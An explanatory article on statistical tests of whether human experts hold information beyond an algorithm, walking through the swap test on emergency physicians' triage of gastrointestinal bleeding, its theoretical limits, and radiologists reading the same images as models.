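# Testing Whether Human Experts Add Information Beyond a Model, and What the Test Can Say About Human Review of AI

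## What it means for an expert to add information

Testing for human expertise means finding out whether a person's predictions contain information that an algorithm working from recorded data does not have. The question comes up wherever a model and a person assess the same cases. A hospital may run a risk score on every new patient but leave the decision to admit to a physician. A radiologist may read the same chest X-ray as an image classifier. AI companies employ people to check outputs that another model could also check. Often the model already predicts well, and someone has to decide whether a human reviewer adds anything. Reviewing takes time and money, but removing a reviewer who catches what the model misses could do damage.

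*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test for this. The test uses past cases in which an expert made a prediction and the truth later came out. It checks whether the expert's predictions still help to predict the truth after accounting for all the information available to the algorithm. The procedure, called ExpertTest, swaps the expert's predictions between near-identical cases to see whether they become less accurate. The same reasoning could in principle apply to people who review AI systems. If a test found that these reviewers add nothing, that would be an argument for having fewer of them.

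### Formulas against experts

People doubt the expert because experts have long done poorly in comparisons with formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, where a person weighs the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, where a formula does the weighing. In about twenty studies the formula did as well or better every time. By 1993, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, there were nearly 140 studies, and very few favoured the clinician. One of their examples comes from the Pennsylvania parole board. Interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects and on the risk of future crime, and none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with how the parolees fared over the next year. A formula with three variables (type of offence, number of convictions, violations of prison rules)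 had a correlation of 0.22. That is also weak, but the interviewers did worse even though they had the same background information and had also talked to the prisoners.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, found that experts were substantially more accurate than mechanical prediction in 6 to 16 per cent of studies. Experts did relatively worse when the material included clinical interviews, where one might have expected them to do best.

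An expert who predicts worse than a model may still have useful information. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine dimensions and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating barely tracked how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings tracked it modestly. The pathologists had picked up relevant information from the slides but combined it poorly in their overall rating.

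Experts have also beaten models. A critical-care physician who had examined the patients beat the APACHE-II scoring system, possibly by noticing things at the bedside that the system did not record. A newer version of the system later beat such judgements. Meehl's rule for a fair contest was that both sides should work from the same data. This is sensible for testing who combines data better, but it excludes anything only the expert could have known, so it leaves open whether a physician who examines a patient has something to add.

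### The null hypothesis

When a patient arrives in an emergency room, the *features*, X, are the recorded information about the case that is available to an algorithm, such as age, pulse and blood tests. The *outcome*, Y, is what turned out to be true of the case, such as whether the patient needed urgent treatment. The *judgement*, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), is the expert's prediction, verdict or decision. A decision to admit can count as a prediction that the patient is in danger. *Private information*, U, is anything the expert knows about the case that is not in the features, which may include the patient's pallor or a remark in conversation. Alur (2023), a lay summary of the work under the same title, also allows for intuition that the expert could not easily explain.

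The claim under test, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, is that judgement and outcome are conditionally independent given the features:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Under the null hypothesis, the judgement provides no further information about the outcome once the features are known. Suppose a physician admitted some patients and sent home others whose records were identical. If the null hypothesis is true, urgent problems are equally common in the two groups, and the same holds for every other record. If urgent problems were more common among the admitted patients, the physician was using information that the record lacks.

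The null hypothesis can hold even for a very good expert, whose judgements may track outcomes closely simply because both depend on the features X. It holds for any expert who works only from X, perhaps with some random inconsistency, however clever their reasoning.

Psychologists working on the older question had a rough version of the same idea. They split a judge's ratings into random inconsistency, a part that a linear formula could reproduce from the inputs, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that only the reproducible part correlated with outcomes, as the null hypothesis would predict. But the analysis applies to judgements made from inputs that a researcher can code, which leaves little room for private information.

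With a limited number of cases, chance alone can make the admitted patients look sicker than the others. The *p-value* is the probability of getting evidence at least this strong against the null hypothesis if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5 per cent. At that threshold, if they tested a hundred experts who had nothing to add, they would still expect to "find" expertise in up to about five. The *false-rejection rate*, or type I error rate, is how often the test rejects the null hypothesis when the expert adds nothing. *Power* is how often the test detects added information when there is some. Power rises with the number of cases and with how much the expert adds. When power is low, a failure to reject may mean only that there were too few cases.

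P-values are commonly misread in two ways. A p-value of 3 per cent does not mean there is a 3 per cent chance that the expert adds nothing. A tiny p-value also does not imply a large contribution, because with enough cases even a trivial contribution will produce one.

### Why accuracy does not answer the question

*Auditing for Human Expertise* contains a simulated example that is small enough to work through by hand. The outcome is

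Y = X + U + noise

where X lies anywhere between −2 and 2 with equal probability, U lies anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm sees X only. The expert sees both X and U but has a crude grasp of them, registering only whether each is positive or negative, and reports

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and the expert's noise is separate from the noise in the outcome.

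Accuracy is usually measured by mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between prediction and outcome. The algorithm does best by predicting X. Its error is then 1.33, of which 1/3 is the variance of U, which it cannot predict, and 1 is noise in the outcome. The expert's error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's. Of this, 1/3 comes from reducing X to its sign, 1/3 from doing the same to U, 1 from noise in the outcome and 1 from the expert's inconsistency. The scale of the expert's reports explains only part of the gap, since the best linear correction, which halves every report, still leaves an error of 1.92.

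The algorithm, then, is much more accurate than the expert. But the expert's report depends on U, which no algorithm that sees only X can recover, however much data its builders have. Subtracting sign(X) from the expert's report and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction reduces the error from 1.33 to about 1.21. Perfect knowledge of U would reduce it to 1, so the expert's report, though a poor forecast, removes more than a third of the error that comes from not seeing U.

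An expert who reports sign(X) + noise and knows nothing of U also has a raw error of 2.67, because in this set-up ignoring U adds exactly as much error as reducing it to its sign. Neither this expert nor one who reported X itself, and so tied with the algorithm, would add any information.

| Who predicts | Mean squared error | After the best linear rescaling | Information beyond X |
|---|---|---|---|
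| Algorithm, using X | 1.33 | 1.33 | none |
| Expert reporting sign(X) + sign(U) + noise | 2.67 | 1.92 | some |
| Expert reporting sign(X) + noise | 2.67 | 2.17 | none |
| Expert reporting X | 1.33 | 1.33 | none |

No cut-off on either column of errors would identify the one expert worth consulting. The swap test did identify that expert, rejecting the null hypothesis in 94 per cent of simulated runs, which is its power in this setting. When the researchers added U to the features, the expert had no private information left, and the test rejected in 3 per cent of runs, a false-rejection rate within the usual limit. The expert's reports were of the same kind both times, so whether they added information depended on which features the algorithm had. The 94 per cent is no reason to expect similar power on real data. Near-identical cases are easy to find when the only feature is a single number,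 but a hospital record has many more columns.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems, separating the value of a system on its own from its marginal value to someone who already has relevant knowledge. A model that reads the same X-ray as a specialist may help a novice a great deal but barely help the specialist. A more accurate model may still add little for the specialist if it improves only at detecting what the specialist can already see.

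### What to hold fixed

Conditioning on something means comparing only cases that are alike in it. So far this has meant comparing cases with the same raw features, but an analyst can condition on other things, and a rejection then supports a different conclusion.

- **The raw features.** A rejection means that the expert has information that no algorithm using those features could supply, whatever its design.
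- **One model's score.** A rejection means that the expert adds something to this particular model, though a better model working from the same features might make the expert redundant.
- **A whole class of models.** A rejection means that no model in the class, say every decision tree below a certain size, can account for what the expert adds.

Finding cases with the same score is much easier than finding cases with the same record, because a score is a single number. But comparing cases by score no longer isolates private information, because an expert who sees only X and uses it better than the model does will also pass the test. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, make the corresponding point about classes of models: the expert may have information missing from the data, may be using a rule that no model in the class can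 express, or both.

This matters a lot to anyone who wants to claim that automation can never replace the physician, though it hardly matters to a hospital that will use one particular score for the next ten years.

### From information to better decisions

People usually pair an expert with a model because they want complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either alone. This requires the null hypothesis to be false. If the expert's judgement adds no information beyond the features, the best prediction from both is the same as the best prediction from the features alone, so no way of combining them can improve on the best algorithm. Combining them can still improve on a mediocre algorithm, which is why one would also test against the score of the model in use. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the judgement adds information, but it does not guarantee any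 gain from combining the two.

An expert can add information without changing any decision. Suppose that missing a disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person, so treatment is the better choice whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in six. The model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance. A physician's opinion might move that to 25 or 70 per cent, which would improve the prediction considerably, but the patient would be treated either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting the human equals the expected loss from sticking with the model's preferred action after hearing the human's opinion. That value is zero if no opinion the human might give would make another action better.

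They then looked at five radiologists reading X-rays for five chest conditions, alongside an image classifier. On average, the radiologists' readings substantially improved the predicted probabilities. When false alarms and misses counted equally, the readings had some estimated decision value in all 25 pairings of radiologist and condition, but when false alarms counted five times as much as misses, they had none in 18 of them. The study treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, so some of the predictive gain may reflect radiologists agreeing with one another, though the decision value depends on how the errors are weighted either way.

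The other reason is that people often fail to use the information available to them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* that many studies have found human-AI teams doing worse than the AI alone. They measure what a human could contribute as the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the model's predictions and the human's decisions, minus the payoff of one who sees only the predictions. Unlike a p-value, this measures the size of the contribution, but it is an upper bound, and actual teams may fall well short of it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, trace part of the shortfall to people not knowing how good the AI's information is compared with their own. They show that a decision-maker can still guarantee an improvement when the two sides' errors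 are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to err high where the other errs low.

Dawes and colleagues had encountered the problem decades earlier. In one experiment, researchers asked people which of two baseball players had won an award, and told them, correctly, that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70 per cent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who did not, apparently because they relied on this rule less. Both groups would have scored higher by always choosing the player from the higher-placed team. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that only a few such studies existed. They advised adding what experts notice, including their overall impressions, to the formula as further variables, instead of asking experts to correct the formula. A rejection in the swap test is a good reason to try adding the expert's judgement to the model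 in this way.

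## Emergency physicians and a bleeding risk score

About 530,000 people a year in the United States receive treatment for acute gastrointestinal bleeding, which is sudden bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency physician has to decide which patients need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding and which can safely go home. The cause is often unknown at that point, because finding it reliably requires an endoscopy, which is invasive and expensive. *Auditing for Human Expertise* uses this decision as the first real case for the swap test.

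Physicians can use a formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which has nine inputs. Four are measurements: urea in the blood, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure and pulse. Four more are yes-or-no items: heart failure, liver disease, fainting, and black stools, a sign of digested blood. The last is the patient's sex, which determines how haemoglobin is scored. The formula sorts each measurement into a few bands (only two for pulse) and adds up points for a total between 0 and 23. Under US and international guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can go home. The score dates from 2000, and *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used for identifying low-risk patients.

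The researchers collected 3,617 cases from three hospitals in one academic health system, covering 2014 to 2018. The features, X, were the nine inputs in their banded form. The judgement, Ŷ, was the physician's decision, coded 1 for admission and 0 for discharge. The outcome, Y, was 1 if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back bleeding within 30 days.

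### Accuracy of the physicians and the score

The physicians admitted 86 per cent of these patients, though only about 42 per cent had an adverse outcome. The table compares the physicians with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it sends home.

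| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Admit above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Admit above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Admit above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Admit above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

A cut-off of 7 gives the best accuracy, but it sends home 27 per cent of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome. Out of 100 patients, 42 of them heading for an adverse outcome, the physicians would miss fewer than one and admit about 44 unnecessarily, while the cut-off would miss 11 and admit 9 unnecessarily. The physicians therefore avoid about 11 misses by making 35 extra admissions, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The people who write the guidelines evidently think it is, because they expect an algorithmic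 rule for this decision to catch at least 99 per cent of the patients who need treatment, as Alur and colleagues point out.

At this level of caution, the physicians and the score perform similarly. Admitting everyone who scores above 0 matches the physicians' sensitivity with slightly worse specificity. Admitting everyone who scores above 1 lowers sensitivity by about one percentage point and raises specificity by nine. Someone could reasonably prefer either, but that preference wouldn't show whether the physicians know anything that the score's nine inputs leave out.

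### The swap test, step by step

If the physicians had nothing to go on beyond the record, exchanging their decisions on two patients with identical records should do no harm on average. The swap test makes such exchanges at random, many times over, and checks how often the result is as good as what the physicians did. In detail:

1. **Match.** Scale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and compute the distance between every two patients. Take the closest pair and set it aside, then take the closest pair among the remaining patients, and go on until there are L pairs. This is a "greedy" procedure, because it always takes the best pair available at the moment.
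2. **Compute the loss.** The loss, F, is a measure of how wrong the judgements are. Here it is the share of wrong decisions among the matched patients.
3. **Swap.** For each pair, toss a fair coin. On heads, exchange the two judgements. Leave the features and outcomes where they are.
4. **Repeat.** Do this K times, starting from the original data each time, to get K artificial datasets, and compute the loss on each. The researchers used K = 1,000.
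5. **Rank.** Find the proportion of artificial datasets whose loss is lower than the real one, settling each tie with another coin toss. This proportion, τ, serves as the p-value, apart from a small correction of 1/(K + 1).

In symbols, with D₀ for the real data and D₁ to D_K for the artificial ones,

τ = (1/K) × (number of k for which F(D_k) is below F(D₀), ties going either way at random)

The last step works because, under the null hypothesis and with identical records within each pair, the real dataset is one more draw from the process that generated the artificial ones. Statisticians call such datasets exchangeable. The real loss is then equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it lands in the best 5 per cent about 5 per cent of the time. The analyst needs pairs in which both arrangements were equally likely, but doesn't need a theory of how physicians make decisions.

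### Informative pairs

When judgements and outcomes are both yes or no, most swaps don't change the loss. If the physicians admitted both patients, swapping the decisions leaves the data the same. If both patients had an adverse outcome, the loss is the same whichever one the physicians admitted. A swap can change the loss only in an *informative pair*, where the two patients differ in both judgement and outcome. It raises the loss if the physicians had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome, and lowers it if they had admitted the other one.

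A harmful swap adds one miss and one unnecessary admission, and a helpful swap removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other. This is an advantage over the accuracy comparison, whose result does depend on it.

The researchers ran the test with five values of L:

| Pairs (L) | Informative pairs | Swaps that hurt | Swaps that help | Pairs with different records | Reported p-value |
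|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | 2 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 2 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | 4 | 265 | below 0.001 |

The row for 100 pairs is small enough to check by hand. It has six informative pairs, and in the real data the physicians had five of them the right way round and one the wrong way round. The other 94 pairs can be ignored. Six coin tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely results, and each result leaves some number of the six pairs the wrong way round:

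- In 1 of the 64, no pair is the wrong way round, so the loss is lower than the real one.
- In 6 of the 64, exactly one pair is the wrong way round, so the loss ties with the real one. Half of these count, which makes 3.
- In the other 57, the loss is higher.

The p-value is therefore (1 + 3)/64 = 0.0625. The reported 0.061 comes from 1,000 random datasets, and chance could easily explain the difference.

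Counting half the ties slightly favours the expert. The classical sign test counts all of them, which would give 7/64, or 0.11. If there were only four informative pairs and the expert ordered all of them correctly, half-counting would give a p-value of 1/32, about 3 per cent, although an expert with nothing to add would order all four correctly one time in sixteen. The choice matters only when there are this few informative pairs.

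It hardly matters at 1,000 pairs, where the same calculation, with 42 informative pairs against 2, gives a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion. The table lists "below 0.001" only because 1,000 artificial datasets cannot produce a smaller p-value. The result for 100 pairs misses the usual 5 per cent threshold, but it does not conflict with this, because those 100 were an arbitrary selection from 1,543 equally good matches, all pairs with identical records.

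When the researchers paired everyone they could, only 70 of the 1,808 pairs, or about 4 per cent, were informative. An informative pair requires one discharged patient and two patients with different outcomes, and the physicians discharged only about 500 people. The dataset of 3,617 patients therefore provided about as much information for the test as 70 coin tosses. That was enough here because the split was so lopsided, but it would not be enough to detect a slight advantage.

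### How far to trust the result

In the run with 1,000 pairs, the physicians correctly ordered 95 per cent of the informative pairs with identical records. This result is strong, but explaining it requires care.

One concern is that physicians see a patient's actual pulse, while the test, like the score, uses only a high or low category. Patients who match on these categories may still differ in recorded measurements that an algorithm could use. To check this, the researchers reran the test with the original measurements. No two patients matched exactly, but for up to 1,000 pairs the matches were very close, and the informative pairs still favored the physicians 36 to 6. The researchers also matched patients on the total score alone, which tests the narrower claim that physicians add something to this particular formula. With 1,000 pairs, the result was 36 to 3. The p-value was below 0.001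 in both reruns.

Another problem is how the study measured outcomes for patients who went home. The researchers could see returns only to hospitals in the same system, so a patient who went elsewhere counted as a correct discharge. An urgent procedure also counted as an adverse outcome, and a patient at home cannot have one that night, so the decision to admit or discharge may itself have affected the outcome. The researchers argue that the problem is limited because a gastroenterologist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and because most wrongly discharged patients should show up as returns. For the difference of 42 against 2 to arise without any expertise, adverse outcomes would have to be recorded only about a twentieth as often among discharged patients as among identical patients in hospital. Missing data on that scale seems unlikely, though a smaller amount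 could have exaggerated the physicians' advantage.

The result also comes from many physicians pooled together. It is evidence that some of them used information outside the nine inputs for some patients, but a hospital could not infer from it that any particular physician does.

### When the pairs are only nearly identical

If every pair has identical records, an expert who adds nothing will pass the test at most 5.1 per cent of the time, for a 5 per cent threshold and 1,000 artificial datasets. Pairs that merely resemble each other weaken this guarantee. The first theorem in *Auditing for Human Expertise* puts the following limit on the false-rejection rate, where α is the chosen threshold:

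P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1)

ε measures how far the fair coin's probability in step 3 is from the true probability. Suppose the physicians use only the record, and admit 52 per cent of patients with record A and 50 per cent of patients with the slightly different record B. If they see one patient of each kind and admit exactly one, the probability that they admit the patient with record A is 0.52. A fair coin gives 0.5, so it is off by 0.02. More generally, let r be the odds of the observed arrangement against the swapped one when the expert has no private information. The discrepancy for a pair is |1/(1 + r) − 1/2|, and ε is the largest discrepancy among the L pairs. Identical records give r = 1 and ε = 0.

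The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.02 brings the term 1 − (1 − ε)^L to 0.87, which makes the guarantee useless. Even with an ε of 0.001, a nominal 5 per cent test could give a false positive up to about 15 per cent of the time. These are worst cases, and the true rate may be much lower, but an analyst cannot easily find out.

Nobody can calculate ε without knowing how the expert decides. The theory therefore assumes that the expert's judgements vary smoothly with the record. For any two records x and x′, the probability of any given judgement differs by a factor of at most 1 + C‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the records and C is some constant. Physicians satisfy this if they become gradually more willing to admit patients as blood pressure falls. They violate it if they admit everyone with haemoglobin below 10 and nobody above, because two otherwise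 identical patients at 9.9 and 10.1 would get opposite decisions. The theory does allow the outcome to change abruptly between similar records.

Under this assumption, ε shrinks as the partners get closer. With continuous features, the largest gap within a good set of pairs shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. Halving the gap takes twice as many cases when there is one feature and 2⁹ = 512 times as many when there are nine.

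By the second theorem, the false-rejection rate approaches α as n grows, provided that the number of pairs, L, grows more slowly than n^(1/d). For 3,617 patients and nine continuous features, n^(1/d) is about 2.5. The condition concerns growth rates, so it does not limit the analyst to two pairs, but it gives little assurance that the false-rejection rate will be close to α with hundreds of pairs. The triage study avoids this problem because its banded features allow exact matches.

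The researchers also ran a simulation in which the test fails badly. They drew 500 cases with three features, each between 0 and 10. The outcome and the expert's judgement were each the sum of the features plus separate noise. This expert knew nothing beyond the features, so any rejection of the null hypothesis was false. The rate of false rejections rose sharply as L increased, and the test rejected every time when it used all 500 cases, in 250 pairs.

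Suppose two partners' feature sums differ by δ. The partner with the higher sum tends to have both the higher outcome and the higher judgement, so swapping the judgements usually makes them less accurate. In this set-up, a swap raises an imperfect pair's expected squared error from 4 to 4 + 2δ². Over 250 pairs, these increases add up to what looks like overwhelming evidence of expertise.

Pairing everyone gives the test more power, but pairs with different records can cause false rejections. In the triage data, this problem could affect the run with 1,808 pairs, because 265 of them had different records, but not the run with 1,000 pairs. When the researchers paired everyone using the original measurements, some partners were more than 30 per cent of the maximum possible distance apart, and the researchers acknowledge that false rejections are a serious danger there.

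### Why every such test needs an assumption

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that a useful test needs some assumption, such as smoothness, when the features are continuous. If a test's false-rejection rate is at most α in every situation where the null hypothesis is true, its power is also at most α in every situation where the null hypothesis is false. The chance of detecting real expertise is then no higher than the permitted false-alarm rate, however many cases the analyst collects.

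To see roughly why, suppose a physician's decisions and the patient's outcome both depend on the ninth decimal place of the patient's recorded haemoglobin. The physician uses only the record, so the null hypothesis is true. But no two patients share the same nine decimals, so in any real dataset these decisions would look just like those of a physician who had noticed something at the bedside that isn't in the record. A test that never rejects the null hypothesis for the first physician therefore can't reject it for the second.

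Testing for ordinary independence, with no features to hold fixed, is much easier. The analyst can shuffle one variable and see whether the association disappears. This also works when the features take only a few values, because the analyst can shuffle among cases with the same value and then combine the results. Shah and Peters point out that their theorem does not cover features with only a few values, which is the situation that exact matching creates.

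The smoothness assumption rules out a physician whose decisions depend on tiny decimal differences in the record, and no actual physician decides that way. So with one or two features, the assumption carries very little risk. The risk grows with many features, because a patient's nearest match may have a very different record, and ordinary use of the record can then look like private information. This already happened in the simulation with three features.

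### Other tests of the same hypothesis

The swap test is deliberately simple, and statisticians have other options:

- **Conditional randomization tests** replace the real judgements with new ones, drawn from the distribution of judgements given the features, and check whether the real ones fit the outcomes better. They are valid if the analyst knows that distribution. For physicians this would mean having an accurate model of how they decide.
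- **Conditional permutation tests** use the same distribution to reshuffle the real judgements. The swap test is a close relative that allows exchanges only between neighbours, and so does without the model.
- **Kernel tests** use flexible measures of similarity to look for any remaining association between judgement and outcome. *Auditing for Human Expertise* suggests them for records with many features, where close pairs run out and the swap test loses power. The theorem applies to them too. For one popular version, the false-rejection rate settles at α in the long run, but no sample size is large enough for every situation.
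- **Comparing predictors** means training one model on the features and another on the features plus the judgement, then seeing which does better on new cases. This measures the gain directly, but the answer depends on the learning algorithm, and most algorithms do not provide a p-value that is as easy to interpret.

Shah and Peters propose their own test, the generalised covariance measure. The analyst uses the features to predict the judgement and, separately, the outcome, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. If patients whom physicians admit more readily than expected from the record also tend to do worse than expected from it, the physicians probably know something that isn't in the record. The method needs both predictions to be accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This is still an assumption, but statisticians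 have long experience of judging whether a regression fits. The test can miss information that helps with some patients and misleads with others, because the covariances may cancel.

### How much the physicians' information is worth

In 2024, Alur and colleagues reused data on the same 3,617 patients to compare predictors with and without the physicians' decisions. They built the predictors on 2,893 patients and tested them on the other 724. The 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of people. The data are sufficient to show that physicians add information on average, but far too sparse to show which patients they add it for.

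Grouping patients by their total score gave larger groups. In these, the physicians' decisions were informative for patients with scores from 6 to 11 and for those just above or below the cut-off of 2. As a compromise between these two groupings, the researchers then sorted patients into seven groups such that no shallow decision tree (at most three yes-or-no questions about the record) could do much more to separate high-risk from low-risk patients within a group. The physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes inside these groups, so a slightly better formula with the same inputs would probably not have made the physicians redundant.

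Adding the physicians' decisions to the predictions, however, did little to improve accuracy. On the 724 held-out patients, the mean squared error was 0.136 with the decisions and 0.144 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is compatible with the very small p-values from the swap test. The physicians admitted most patients whatever their condition, so most decisions carried little information, and 724 patients is a small sample for detecting a reduction in error of about 5 per cent.

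The physicians' information may still be useful if a hospital uses it selectively. For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. Alur and colleagues evaluated all 2,187 combinations. One consults the physician only in the group where physicians' judgement seemed to add most, and automates 86 per cent of decisions. Among patients without an adverse outcome, it cut the share admitted unnecessarily from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent, but sensitivity fell to 97.4 per cent, below the 99 per cent that the guidelines recommend. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the combination using the same patients on whom they measured its performance.

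### What a richer record might absorb

The physicians' advantage over the nine inputs might come from impressions that nobody could write down, or from facts that a fuller record would include. Use of blood-thinning drugs is an obvious candidate. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, and the Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include them, but a physician can ask about them. *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding*, a 2025 review, notes that few bleeding scores take such drugs into account but describes a machine-learning score that does. If a model included those drugs among its features, a physician whose whole advantage came from asking about them would no longer add anything.

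Newer models predict better than the old score. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model* (2024), Shung, Chan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the swap test, trained a model on data available in the hospital's computer system within four hours of a patient's arrival. When tested on 926 patients at another hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.89 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher risk estimate than one without it. At a cut-off that identified 99 per cent of the patients who needed treatment, the model correctly classified 37.9 per cent of the others as very low risk, compared with 18.5 per cent for the score.

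In the triage data, the physicians sent home 24 per cent of the patients without an adverse outcome, also at about 99 per cent sensitivity. The two studies differ in their patients and in how they define the outcome, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the newer model would beat the physicians on accuracy by more than the old score did. It doesn't show whether the newer model would also account for the information the physicians use, and Shung and colleagues compared their model with other scores, not with physicians' decisions. To find out, one would run the swap test again, matching patients on the new model's inputs or, more practically, on its output.

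A hospital record that grows richer over four hours may also come to reflect what the physician thinks, for instance through the tests the physician orders. Matching patients on such entries would hide some of the physician's expertise, because the record would already contain it. The test might then find that the physician adds nothing to the model, even though the model works only because the record includes the physician's judgments.

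*A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) reports a further improvement over the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Its 16-input model predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.88 among 7,166 patients from a separate health system, compared with 0.77 for the older score. But predicting deaths is not the fairest test of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which was designed to predict the need for treatment. That need is also closer to what an emergency physician has to decide.

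Large language models did worse than this score in the one comparison between them, but that comparison has serious flaws. Rajabnia, Davoodi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients*, gave the records of 384 patients in Iran to five models, including GPT-5. They concluded that all five did worse than the Glasgow-Blatchford score, and that combining a model with the score did not improve on the score alone. But the share of high-risk patients works out to about 60 per cent from the published figures for the score and about 28 per cent from those for GPT-5. The researchers therefore seem to have graded the score and the models against different answers, and the ranking is unreliable. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

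The study is poorly suited to detecting human expertise in any case. Rajabnia and colleagues counted patients as high-risk largely because they had low blood pressure, a fast pulse, fainting, shock or signs of continuing bleeding at presentation. Most of these facts were in the records that the models received. When the outcome does little more than restate the features, the null hypothesis is close to true by definition, and even an excellent physician would appear to add almost nothing.

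## Radiologists reading the same images as the algorithms

An emergency physician can get private information by looking at the patient. A radiologist who receives only the same chest X-ray as the algorithm has no private information, because anything the radiologist sees in the image is already among the features. The null hypothesis is then true of every radiologist, regardless of skill.

The proof takes two lines. Write the judgement as Ŷ = g(X, e), where g is the radiologist's way of reading images and e is personal noise, such as tiredness or a slip of the hand, which has no connection with the outcome once X is fixed. Then

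P(Y = y and Ŷ = ŷ | X = x) = P(Y = y and g(x, e) = ŷ | X = x)

= P(Y = y | X = x) × P(Ŷ = ŷ | X = x)

The first line fills in the image. In the second line, only e can still change the judgement, and e is unrelated to the outcome. The probability therefore splits into two factors, which means the judgement and the outcome are conditionally independent given the image.

The argument fails if the radiologist has information the algorithm lacks, for instance from knowing which ward sent the image or viewing it at a higher resolution. Otherwise, there is no point in testing whether the radiologist adds information beyond the full image. Such a test could not use exact matching anyway, since no two X-rays are identical.

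Even when an algorithm and a radiologist read the same image, the algorithm may not extract everything the image contains. The radiologist could notice a pattern that every existing model misses, which would matter to a hospital choosing among those models. It is therefore useful to test whether the radiologist gets information from the image that the available models do not.

### Sets of cases that the models cannot tell apart

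Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start by choosing a class of models, F. This could be a handful of existing products, or everything that a certain type of neural network could learn. They then look for sets of cases within which none of these models is of much use. A set S is *α-indistinguishable* if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

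Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. When outcomes and judgements are both yes or no, it has a simple form:

Cov(Y, Ŷ) = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

Here p is the share of cases that are positive, TPR (the true positive rate) is the sensitivity, and FPR (the false positive rate) is one minus the specificity (the true negative rate). The covariance is zero for a reader who says "positive" at the same rate for positive and negative cases, and its largest possible value is 0.25.

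If α is small, the outputs of models in the class add almost no information about a case once we know it belongs to S, though knowing that it belongs to S may itself be very informative. The cases in S need not look alike to a person. A division of all cases into such sets is a *multicalibrated partition*. In the triage study, Alur and colleagues used this method to reduce more than 5,000 possible patient records to the seven groups of bleeding patients.

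Indistinguishable sets are easy to find when there are only a few existing models. A set is indistinguishable if each model gives nearly the same output for every case in it (a range of at most 4α per model is enough). An analyst can therefore run all the models on every case and group the cases on which each model gives similar outputs, without retraining the models or seeing their training data.

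For an infinite class, the analyst uses boosting instead. The analyst builds a single predictor, h, and keeps correcting it as long as some model in F can substantially reduce the error among cases with the same value of h. When no model can, each group of cases with the same value of h becomes one of the sets. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult for very rich classes.

If F contained every calculation a human mind could perform on an X-ray, an expert who still added something would have to have private information. If F is a narrower class, an expert who adds something might not have any private information.

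### Using the expert within each set

Once the sets exist, the method for using the expert is simple:

1. For each set, collect past cases with the expert's judgements and the outcomes.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the judgement alone.
3. For a new case, find its set and apply that set's regression to the expert's judgement.

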